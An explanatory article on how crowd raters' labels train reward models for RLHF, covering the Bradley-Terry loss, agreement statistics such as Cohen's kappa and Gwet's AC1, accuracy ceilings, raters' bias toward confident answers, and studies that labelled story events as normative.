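# Crowd-Sourced Labels for Reward Models and What Agreement Between Raters Shows

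## How do human labels become a reward model?

A reward model is trained on labels that people have given to texts, and it then gives other texts a numerical score. Developers use the score to train a second model, usually a chatbot, or to pick the best of several outputs from it. The overall technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF suits goals that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as a clear explanation or a kind tone.

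Companies and laboratories get many of the labels from crowd raters, paid workers they recruit through online platforms without requiring expertise in the subject. Two raters often label the same item differently, and researchers report how often their labels match as a measure of agreement. What this measure can show about a reward model depends on how the labels were produced and how training uses them.

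### Category labels and preference labels

A rater may read a single text and put it in a category. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) wanted a classifier that separates normative text, which describes behaviour that conforms to a society's expectations, from non-normative text, which describes departures from them. They began with 1,387 sentences from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the comic supplied the labels. They also used plot points from an old handbook for fiction writers and summaries of science fiction series. These had no labels, so the researchers paid workers in the United States to mark each item as normative or non-normative, with five workers per item.

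A preference label is a judgement that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such labels for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt from best to worst. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons, minus any ties, which the researchers dropped. Raters also graded each response's quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content, but OpenAI trained the reward model only on the rankings.

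According to Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone trains on pairs that record only which response the rater chose and which the rater rejected. Some interfaces also ask how much better the chosen response is, on a scale of up to eight points, but these ratings are kept separate from the training pairs, so the pairs record "slightly better" and "much better" identically.

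### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models start as a language model. Developers remove the part that predicts the next word and attach a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of the whole text into one number. They then train the model so that this number fits the labels.

For category labels the procedure is ordinary classification. The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1, and training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's category. Preference labels need one more idea, because no rater has said how good either response is. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, supplies it by tying the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores:

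P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the wider the gap, the closer the probability comes to 1. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, write the same relation the other way round: the gap in scores is the logarithm of the odds that A wins. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, follows directly:

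Loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs

Suppose a user asks why bread rises. Response A explains yeast in two sentences, response B takes a page, and a partly trained reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69 percent chance that a rater picks A. If the rater picks A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater picks B, it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Training then adjusts the scores to lower the loss, widening the gap after a vote for A and narrowing it after a vote for B. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap equals the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen, which is 0.31 after a vote for A and 0.69 after a vote for B, so the less likely a label was under the model, the more strongly it pushes the scores.

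Suppose five raters judge the pair, and four prefer A while one prefers B. The loss on that pair is lowest when the model predicts a probability of 0.8 that a rater prefers A, which corresponds to a gap of ln 4, or about 1.39, between the two scores. If only one rater judges the pair and picks A, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and only the labels on similar pairs and a short training run limit the gap. Lambert notes that developers commonly make just one pass over the data to avoid overfitting, which here means learning the quirks of particular labels.

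The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and the score has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting the scores so that responses written by their own raters averaged 0. The formula also contains no term for who the rater was. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, lists ambiguity, fatigue, instructions, expertise and conflicts of value among the things that shape real labels. Its only defense of the Bradley-Terry model is that it yields a simple loss. In an early application where people chose between pairs of short video clips, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) added a constant probability of rater error to account for people occasionally making mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

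### What optimisation does to an error

In the reinforcement learning step the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left to itself this process drifts towards odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution to this trade-off:

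new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(score / τ)

The constant τ sets the strength of the penalty, and a small τ makes the penalty weak. Because the score is in an exponential, small differences in score can produce large differences in behaviour.

Suppose a language model at first produces two responses equally often, and some habit of the raters gives one of them an undeserved lead of 0.1 in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this small lead corresponds to raters choosing that response 52.5 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues set their penalty constant to 0.02. At that value, full optimisation multiplies the odds of the favoured response by exp(5), about 148, so that it makes up more than 99 percent of the two. A real training run stops well short of this optimum, and the main InstructGPT models had a further term in their objective, so the figure shows the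 direction of the effect, not its size in practice. The same effect occurs when the lead reflects a real preference. If raters really do split 52.5 to 47.5, full optimisation would nearly eliminate the response that the minority prefers.

Some labeling errors do not grow in this way. Shen and colleagues randomly swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 30 percent of the pairs in four public datasets. The reward models they then trained kept between 79 and 95 percent of their best accuracy. Arithmetic explains much of this result. If 90 percent of raters would prefer A and chance flips 30 percent of the labels, A still wins 66 percent of the recorded votes. The reward gap that fits the data shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.66, but A still scores higher, and accuracy measures only which response scores higher. Shen and colleagues also observed this shrinkage, as predicted probabilities moved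 towards one half. A reward model can therefore do well on accuracy even when the sizes of its gaps are badly wrong, and the exponential acts on those sizes.

Systematic labelling errors are more dangerous than random ones, because collecting more data of the same kind reinforces them. InstructGPT, for example, tended to hedge. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that too many unpredictable factors were involved to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions caused this by telling raters to reward epistemic humility. Raters would then have favoured answers that hedged, the reward model would have learned that preference, and optimisation would have trained InstructGPT to satisfy it. They did not test this by training on labels made under other instructions, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is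 correct, the raters could all have agreed with one another, and a check on agreement would not have detected the problem.

### Who the raters are

Some projects recruit raters from open marketplaces, while others hire something close to a staff. Frazier and colleagues found their workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where anyone registered can do small tasks for a fee, and managed the work through a service called TurkPrime. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. A screening test measured how well candidates recognised and handled sensitive prompts and how often their labels matched the researchers' own. Those who passed received training, detailed written instructions and access to a chat room where the researchers answered questions. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) says that raters are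 also usually required to have a good education and excellent English. Raters can meet all these requirements without being subject experts. The InstructGPT test did not require knowledge of medicine or law, and OpenAI generally told raters to skip items that called for expertise they lacked.

Screened raters agreed with one another less often than unscreened ones, contrary to what one might expect. Contractors who had passed the screening test gave the same answer as a colleague 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent for a separate group from the same vendors that had taken no test and produced no training data. This comparison gives no evidence that screening raises agreement, but it does not show that screening lowers it, because the two groups may not have judged the same items.

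Nineteen of the InstructGPT raters, fewer than half the team, answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 percent, and Americans 17 percent. Seventeen agreed that their pay was fair, though the survey came from the people who had hired them.

Later projects have published much less. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis which found that developers of major models almost stopped reporting their raters' background and training after 2022. Lambert puts a typical contract with a labelling vendor at around $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away while the two sides settle on a method. Laboratories normally keep their labelling instructions private. The fullest public account of who the raters are and what instructions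 they follow therefore describes a project from 2022.

Instead of hiring raters, some developers now ask chatbot users to choose between two responses. These users know what they wanted from the answer, but nobody has screened them, and some click without reading. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes identifying careless users by drawing the two responses from a stronger and a weaker model and tracking how often each user picks the stronger model's response. A careless user will pick it about half the time, but so will an attentive user who likes the weaker model's style.

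### Human labels alongside AI-written ones

Training sets from 2025 and 2026 often mix human choices with labels that no person made from scratch. *RightDiff* (2026) trains a generative reward model, which writes out a judgement instead of giving only a score, on about 109,000 pairs from public sources. One source, HelpSteer3, contains preferences from human annotators with written reasons. Another is a large collection that its makers curated with automatic rules and human verification. A third pairs computer programs with copies that have deliberately inserted bugs, so the correct version is always labelled as better. Lambert describes the same method for mathematics, where a correct solution is ranked above an incorrect one without relying on anyone's opinion.

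AI systems also grade responses directly, as GPT-4 did for the widely used UltraFeedback dataset, and check existing labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) ran a separate reward model over several preference datasets, some annotated by humans and some by GPT, and found a non-negligible number of pairs in which the rejected response scored higher than the chosen one. The study treats these pairs as potentially misaligned. But a reward model's scores also depend on earlier labels, so a mismatch doesn't show which source is wrong.

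### One label per item

Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT had a single rater, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to cost. With 10,000 labels, a developer can cover 10,000 comparisons with one rater each or 2,000 with five, and developers have usually chosen the larger set. Shen and colleagues quote an estimate, from one summarisation dataset, that each doubling of the data adds about 1.1 percent to a reward model's accuracy. At that rate, the fivefold larger set would add about 2.5 points, a small but measurable gain.

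When each item has only one label, agreement on that item can't be measured. If 95 of 100 raters would choose A in one pair and 55 would in another, single labels can record both as a win for A. A reward model can recover part of the difference by pooling many similar pairs, since the close ones will show wins in both directions. But it cannot tell whether those mixed results come from careless raters, raters with different tastes, or real differences between the items. Having many comparisons doesn't solve this, because all the pairs from one InstructGPT ranking reflect one person's opinion. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as though they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from a prompt together.

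Collecting a single label per comparison has become so common that researchers now simulate it. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison, but keeps only one at random to match typical practice. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), by contrast, needs the share of raters who preferred each response. It had to discard most of the comparisons in one of its datasets because only a small subset had two or more labels.

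Even when several people label each item, the published file may contain only their combined verdict. Xu and colleagues classify the major public preference datasets as either single-rater or merged in this way. There are now a few exceptions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) found four public datasets it could use to study disagreement, including MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, each with between 8,000 and 40,000 comparisons after processing. HelpSteer2 at first included only the average of its annotators' scores. A later update added the individual scores, which let outsiders see which items the raters disagreed on.

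## What does an agreement figure measure?

When a dataset keeps every rater's label, as HelpSteer2 now does, researchers can calculate how often the raters agree. They usually report one number for the whole dataset. Several different statistics are called agreement, and the same labels can score well on one and very poorly on another.

### Raw agreement and agreement by luck

Raw agreement is the share of pairs of raters who give the same item the same label. With two raters, this is simply the share of items on which they match. With more raters, researchers count the matching pairs within each item and then average over the items. If k of n raters choose label A and the rest choose B, the agreement on that item is:

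[k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

Five raters form ten pairs. If four choose A and one chooses B, six pairs match, so pairwise agreement is 60 percent even though 80 percent of the votes went to A. A three-to-two split gives 40 percent, the lowest possible score with five raters and two labels.

Some of these matches happen by chance. Two people who label at random will match half the time if there are two equally likely labels, and a third of the time if there are three. Chance matches are more frequent when one label is common. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* gives an example in which 95 percent of items belong to one of two categories. Two raters who assign labels at random in those proportions will match 90.5 percent of the time, because 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905.

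Chance-corrected coefficients therefore compare raw agreement, Ao, with the agreement expected from luck, Ae:

coefficient = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than luck would produce, and a negative value means less. Cohen's kappa, the best-known version, is for two raters and uses each rater's own label frequencies. If one rater gives label A to a share p₁ of the items and the other gives it to a share p₂, then:

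Ae = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two raters sort 100 remarks into statements and requests for information, and they agree on 70. One rater labels 30 remarks as statements and the other labels 40, so the agreement expected by chance (Ae) is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35.

The same two people rarely label every item in a crowd-sourced dataset. Fleiss's kappa allows more than two raters and pools all their labels into one set of frequencies, so different people can label different items, but every item needs the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha drops that requirement, which helps when some raters skip items. It also lets researchers weight disagreements by seriousness, so that "slightly better" against "much better" can count for less than two opposite choices. Alpha is 1 minus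 the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. When no labels are missing and all disagreements count equally, it differs from Fleiss's kappa only by a small-sample correction, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows for yes-or-no labels.

### When one label is rare

Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 texts. If each uses both labels equally often, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. If the labels are "harmful" and "safe" and each rater marks 90 texts as safe, chance agreement rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and kappa falls to (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11.

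The counts justify a negative score, even though the two raters matched on four texts in five. Each rater flagged ten texts as harmful, and they disagreed on twenty, so they flagged none in common. They agreed only on texts they both marked safe, so a developer who wants to find harmful ones learns nothing from comparing the two raters.

Long checklists create the same problem. Menzner and Leidner describe three raters who looked for 31 types of bias in sentences from news articles. On one sentence, one rater ticked two types that neither of the others did. Raw agreement on that sentence was still 89 percent because all three left most boxes empty.

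Kappa can also be low when raters give almost every item the same label. For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks AI harms through social media comments, two annotators checked the output of an automated system and judged most of it correct. In some subsets one annotator gave every item the same label, and kappa was exactly 0. If one rater marks everything as correct, raw agreement and chance agreement both equal the share of items that the other rater marks as correct, so kappa is 0 whether the two match on 60 percent of items or 99 percent.

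The statistician Kilem Gwet designed a coefficient called AC1 for such cases. It uses the general formula but calculates chance agreement for two labels as 2p(1 − p), where p is the pooled share of one label. At an even split this is 0.5, the same as for kappa. At 90/10 it is 0.18, so the two raters who never flagged the same text score (0.80 − 0.18) / 0.82, about 0.76.

Statisticians disagree about whether AC1 is an improvement on kappa. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the labels, as though raters had assigned all of them at random. Helena Kraemer and her colleagues defend kappa, arguing that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the items are nearly all alike. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, favor AC1 after comparing the two on ratings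 of 57 medical trials. The choice of measure can change the interpretation of a result. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, one pair of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder scored 0.565 on kappa and 0.757 on AC1. On a popular scale for kappa, these scores are "moderate" and "substantial", although *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying that scale to AC1.

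AC1 can be high even when raters agree only by chance, as Menzner and Leidner point out. If two raters each flag a random 10 percent of texts without reading them, they match 82 percent of the time. Their kappa is 0, as it should be, but their AC1 is (0.82 − 0.18) / 0.82, or 0.78. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports AC1 for crowd raters who marked errors in the output of language models. It was 0.94 for whether the model had refused to answer and 0.64 for factual errors. In a later experiment by the same researchers, about 3.5 percent of ordinary outputs were refusals. If refusals were equally rare in the first experiment, raters who marked 3.5 percent of outputs at random would have scored about 0.93. Refusals are easy to spot, so the raters probably did agree on them, but the 0.94 is weak evidence that they did.

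For rare labels, kappa is better than raw agreement for testing whether raters can tell the items apart. But a kappa near 0 can come from careless raters or from a set with almost no harmful texts. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the coefficient before seeing the results and publishing it with raw agreement and the label frequencies.

Preference labels mostly avoid the problem of uneven label frequencies because developers can shuffle the order of the two responses, so neither position should win much more often than the other. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which the second response won 41.6 percent of the pairs and the first won 36.5 percent, with no clear winner in the rest. With an even split, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus 1. Ignoring ties, the 72.6 percent agreement among InstructGPT's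 screened raters would then give a kappa of about 0.45. The same agreement on harm labels with an 80/20 split would give a kappa of about 0.14, so comparing raw agreement between the two kinds of label means little without the label frequencies.

### The ceiling on a model's accuracy

The best score a model can reach is limited, but the limit is usually higher than the agreement between raters. Researchers often treat the two as the same. For example, the main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance.

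Suppose a share q of all raters would choose response A in some pair, and the rest would choose B. Two raters picked at random both choose A with probability q² and both choose B with probability (1 − q)², so:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

A reward model gives the same responses the same scores every time, so it always picks the same winner. If it picks A, it matches a random rater with probability q. If it picks B, it matches with probability 1 − q. Its best possible accuracy is therefore:

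ceiling = max(q, 1 − q)

If 80 percent of raters pick A (q = 0.8), two raters agree 68 percent of the time, but a model that always picks A matches a rater 80 percent of the time. The model does better than a second rater because it never picks the less popular response. If it sometimes picked B, its expected agreement would be a weighted average of 80 and 20 percent, which is lower. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) states the same limit for any number of labels: the unavoidable error on an item is 1 minus the share of its most popular label.

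Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used a simulation to test whether agreement between raters limits model performance. They created two artificial raters who labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on a single number attached to each item. Each rater labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. Over 100 runs, the two raters had an average kappa of about 0.16 with each other, while a simple model trained on their labels had an average kappa of about 0.35 with them. Runs with higher agreement also tended to have more accurate models, which may be why people take agreement for a limit. The result depends on the model having the information the raters use. When a second number influenced the raters but was hidden from the model, the model could agree with the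 raters less than they agreed with each other.

The ceiling also depends on whether the model is scored against one rater or a majority vote. If five raters label a pair with q = 0.8, the majority chooses A 94 percent of the time. A model can therefore reach 94 percent accuracy against the majority, but only 80 percent against a single rater. With enough raters per item, the ceiling against the majority approaches 100 percent. A reported accuracy of 78 percent could be close to the ceiling or well below it, depending on how many people labelled each test item.

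If a random 30 percent of the test labels are wrong, even a model that picks the better response every time will score only 70 percent. Random errors in the training labels don't impose this limit, as the label-swapping experiment by Shen and colleagues showed.

### What an average hides

Raw agreement of 68 percent can describe very different datasets. In one, raters split 80 to 20 on every item. In another, they are unanimous on 36 percent of the items and evenly divided on the other 64 percent, so average agreement is again 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. A model predicting a single rater's label can reach at most 80 percent accuracy on the first dataset but only 68 percent on the second, because no model can exceed 50 percent on the evenly divided items.

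Every dataset with two labels and 68 percent agreement has a ceiling within this range. If average agreement is a, the ceiling lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. It equals a only when every item is either unanimous or evenly split, and it reaches the top of the range when all items are equally contentious. For InstructGPT's 72.6 percent, again ignoring ties, the range runs from 72.6 to 83.6 percent.

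The two datasets also lead to different reward models. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a well-fitted model of the uniform dataset would put a gap of about 1.39 between the two scores in every pair. In the mixed dataset it would give equal scores in 64 percent of the pairs and very different ones in the rest. Optimising a chatbot against the first model would push it towards the majority's choice everywhere, while optimising it against the second would not push it either way where people are evenly divided. A developer cannot tell from the overall agreement figure which of these reward models the labels support. Artstein, in a separate chapter on annotation, argues more generally against using agreement only to accept or reject a labelling scheme, since a single coefficient can hide differences between items and between raters.

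An average also depends on which items and labels are kept. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. Kappa was 0.489 on the original labels and 0.878 after they removed outlying labels and pairs without a clear winner. The higher figure describes the labels they used for training, but it is weak evidence of how well people agree when they compare two responses.

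### How much three or five votes can show

The calculations above treat q as known, but a developer has only a few votes on each item. If four of five raters prefer A, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all raters who would prefer A runs from about 28 percent to 99 percent. If all five prefer A, the interval still extends down to 48 percent. When raters are evenly divided on an item, a group of five will still vote unanimously one time in 16, and a group of three will do so one time in four. If the true share is 80 percent, the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is 18 percentage points with five votes. Reducing it to 5 points would take 64 votes on that item.

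Averaging over thousands of items makes the overall agreement figure fairly precise, but doesn't always show how agreement varies between items. The table shows what the uniform and mixed datasets would look like with three or five votes per item.

| Votes on an item | Uniform dataset (every item 80/20) | Mixed dataset (36% unanimous, 64% evenly split) |
|---|---|---|
| Three votes: 3–0 | 52% | 52% |
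| Three votes: 2–1 | 48% | 48% |
| Five votes: 5–0 | 32.8% | 40% |
| Five votes: 4–1 | 41.6% | 20% |
| Five votes: 3–2 | 25.6% | 40% |

With three votes per item, the two datasets give identical results. A three-to-nothing vote scores 100 percent agreement and a two-to-one vote scores 33 percent, so the average determines how many items had each result. The individual votes therefore add no information about how contentious the items are, however many items the developer collects. With five votes per item, a developer can distinguish the two datasets by looking across many items, but remains very unsure about any single item.

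Having few votes per item also makes the ceiling look too high. A natural estimate averages the winning side's share of the votes across items, but luck often inflates that share, and the effect is large when there are few votes. With three votes per item, this estimate is 84 percent for both datasets, although the true ceilings are 80 and 68 percent.

Inoshita estimated the unavoidable error in GoEmotions, a collection of texts with emotion labels from about 3.4 raters each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimates ranged from 25.8 to 39.1 percent, depending on the statistical method. A widely used classifier had an error rate of 38.8 percent, so it could have considerable room to improve or almost none. After also allowing for careless labels, Inoshita concluded only that at least about a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable.

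### Raters who agree and are wrong

More votes reduce sampling error, but they don't remove a mistake that most raters make. Statisticians distinguish reliability (repeated measurements give similar results) from validity (they measure the intended thing). Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability, as is test-retest consistency, where the same person labels an item again later. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity, since two witnesses who share a prejudice can agree and both be wrong.

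Under one assumption, agreement puts an upper limit on raters' accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) assumes that one rater being right never makes another less likely to be right. The chance that two raters are both right is then at least the product of their accuracies, and they agree whenever both are right. In a large pool of raters, average accuracy therefore can't exceed the square root of average agreement. If raters agree 68 percent of the time on average, their average accuracy is at most about 82 percent. Agreement doesn't set a lower limit on accuracy, because raters who all make the same mistake agree perfectly.

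Efforts to raise agreement can reduce validity. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were and concentrated on getting high agreement. They got it, but few viewers would have accepted their scheme as a measure of violence, because it put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about a lawman.

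Hosking and colleagues found a shared mistake that matters more directly for reward models. They suspected that people take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. In their second experiment, they gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly, and collected 1,500 outputs. One group of crowd raters marked errors, another scored overall quality, and a third scored how assertive each answer was. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error, to estimate the true error rate.

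The crowd raters missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They even reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers' own check found fewer. Random carelessness would make raters miss errors whatever the tone, but these raters' mistakes shifted with the tone in a common direction. The evidence is limited because the researchers knew what they expected to find when they did their own check, and because the AC1 of 0.64 for factual errors comes from their first experiment, which did not vary the tone. That figure shows that similar raters agreed moderately well on the same kind of question, but it does not measure agreement on the assertive answers.

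The usual safeguards would not have caught the problem. In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested attention by sometimes showing an answer to a different question, and raters scored it below the other answer more than 97 percent of the time. But they also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the question. Their low opinion of the whole answer seems to have affected their other judgements. Taking the most common of several labels doesn't help either when the same cue misleads most of the raters.

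A reward model trained on such labels can match its raters as closely as the ceiling allows and still reward confidence instead of accuracy. In the second experiment, overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, although good answers may simply sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. The models also differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

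## What do crowd raters do when they are told to use their intuition?

Hosking and colleagues asked raters whether an answer contained a factual error, and the raters missed more errors when the answer sounded confident. Many projects ask much vaguer questions, such as whether a reply is better, whether it is harmful, or whether a character in a story is behaving normally. Each rater must then decide what "better", "harmful" or "normally" means before applying it. Research on story sentences is useful here because part of the material comes with an answer key that no crowd rater wrote.

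### Is "surprising" the same as "wrong"?

Frazier and colleagues had crowd workers label 900 plot points from *Plotto*, an old handbook for fiction writers, and 800 events from fans' summaries of science fiction series and films. Five workers labelled each event, and the researchers prompted them to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising given the context. For science fiction, the workers had to judge by the standards of the fictional universe, so that an act would not seem deviant just because it could not happen on Earth. The researchers dropped events on which the votes were too divided.

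Normative behaviour is what a society expects, but "expect" can mean either "predict" or "require". Parents may expect a teenager to lie about homework in the first sense and still expect honesty in the second. Raters who are asked whether a behaviour would surprise them are making a prediction. Their answers identify good behaviour correctly when it is also the usual behaviour, but not when the behaviour is a common fault, such as littering, or a rare virtue, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. Adding context can make the problem worse, because raters who know that someone is a thief won't be surprised when that person steals.

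The published examples suggest that raters did not take the prompt literally. In one, a man heavily in debt forges a friend's name to save himself from ruin. Raters labeled this non-normative, although his debt makes the forgery easy to predict. They gave the same label to a commander who opens fire on two hostile forces while they are distracted, which is unremarkable in a space war. In both cases the raters seem to have judged whether the act was wrong. But Frazier and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the labels, so the examples don't show how often raters did this.

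### Checking raters against a comic

Frazier and colleagues tested people's judgement against the labels that came with the comic *Goofus & Gallant*, normative for Gallant and non-normative for Goofus. Twenty participants tagged sentences from the comic under the same protocol as the story events, and their tags matched these labels 81.8 percent of the time. BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification, reached 90.8 percent after training on half of the comic's sentences.

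An accuracy of 81.8 percent is lower than one might expect for a comic that teaches small children how to behave, and most of the mistakes were normative actions marked as non-normative. When participants called an action normative, they were right 92.5 percent of the time (the precision), but they recognised only 76.8 percent of the normative actions (the recall). This reading assumes that Gallant's actions are the positive class in these figures, as they are in the researchers' labels. Together with the accuracy, the two figures imply that out of every 100 judgements, about 62 concerned Gallant and 38 concerned Goofus, and that participants wrongly marked 14 of Gallant's actions as non-normative and only 4 of Goofus's as normative.

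A question about surprise would produce this pattern, because a boy who always behaves perfectly is surprising. Ambiguity in the sentences could also explain it. In one, a boy says he thinks he broke his father's camera and apologises. Breaking the camera is bad and owning up is good, so a reader who sees only that sentence could choose either label. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because it had no second group of raters who labelled the same sentences without the question about surprise.

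One number in the human results does not fit the others. Frazier and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the labels match the key perfectly and 0 when they match it no better than chance. For the human participants they give 0.277. The counts above imply a much higher value if all the judgements are pooled:

(48 × 34 − 4 × 14) / √(52 × 62 × 38 × 48) ≈ 0.65

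Here 48 and 34 are the correct judgements about Gallant and Goofus, 4 and 14 are the errors, and the numbers under the root are the totals for each label. The same calculation for BERT gives 0.82, which agrees with the published figure. The researchers may have got 0.277 by calculating a coefficient for each person and averaging them, which can give a very different result when each person tags few sentences, or the number may be a mistake. Either way, it is not good evidence that people did badly.

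BERT's higher score does not show that it judges behaviour better than people do. It had been trained on nearly 700 labelled sentences from the comic and could pick up the magazine's idea of good manners and the phrases its writers tend to use, while the participants relied on their own ideas of good manners. Before this training, BERT scored 61.4 percent.

The comic-trained BERT did much worse on the crowd's labels, matching 74.1 percent of them on *Plotto* and 65.0 percent on science fiction. The reported precision and recall imply that about 74 percent of the *Plotto* events were non-normative and about 62 percent of the science fiction events were normative, so always giving the more common label would have scored about as well. Frazier and colleagues nonetheless regard such results as evidence that the classifier transfers to new material. The correlations of 0.34 and 0.38 show that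 BERT had learned something useful, though not much. After further training on crowd labels from each collection, accuracy rose to 83.8 and 87.4 percent. BERT may have learned the new subject matter, or how the crowd used the word "normative", which it could not have learned from the comic.

### From a label to a penalty

Frazier and colleagues only speculated that their classifier could steer another system. In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) tried this on the smallest version of GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. For *Plotto* and science fiction, they used classifiers trained first on the comic's labels and then on the crowd's. The comic-trained classifier transferred poorly to a third collection, ROCStories, which contains five-sentence stories about everyday life, so they trained a classifier directly on new labels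 they gathered for those stories.

They began by training GPT-2 on each collection, so that it would write similar stories. In the second stage GPT-2 received a sentence from the collection and wrote a continuation, which the researchers cut off at the first punctuation mark. The classifier read the whole continuation and gave a value C, which was 1 for normative and 0 for non-normative. They also computed L, the usual training loss averaged over the words of the sentence, and combined the two:

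penalty = ρ × β × (1 − C) × L

total loss = L + penalty

The constant ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor β starts near 1 and falls by 0.05 with each round of training, which makes later adjustments smaller. Suppose L is 3, ρ is 1 and β has fallen to 0.8. A normative sentence then has a total loss of 3, while a non-normative one has a loss of 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4. Training adjusts GPT-2 to reduce this loss, and the cycle repeats with the same opening sentences. The L term is meant to keep the text from breaking into fragments.

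The classifier serves as a very crude reward model. Its output is only 0 or 1, so it leaves out how close a case was. Some of the *Plotto* labels came from votes of five to none and others from votes of four to one, but a sentence that resembles either kind gets the same penalty.

Peng and colleagues hired 70 Mechanical Turk workers to check the results. At least three workers labelled each generated sentence, and the majority decided its label. Neutral sentences counted as normative. The table gives the percentage of sentences judged non-normative before and after the penalty stage, with the relative fall in brackets.

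| Collection | Judged by the classifier | Judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| ROCStories | 64.2 → 26.4 (−59%) | 58.5 → 22.6 (−61%) |
| *Plotto* | 81.3 → 59.2 (−27%) | 72.9 → 53.1 (−27%) |
| Science fiction | 35.1 → 15.8 (−55%) | 26.6 → 18.3 (−31%) |

People saw an improvement in all three collections, which is good evidence that labels from a comic and a lightly instructed crowd can change what a language model writes. The size of the change is less certain because the researchers tested only 50 sentences from each model for *Plotto* and ROCStories. The 20-point fall in the figures from human raters for *Plotto* therefore has a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

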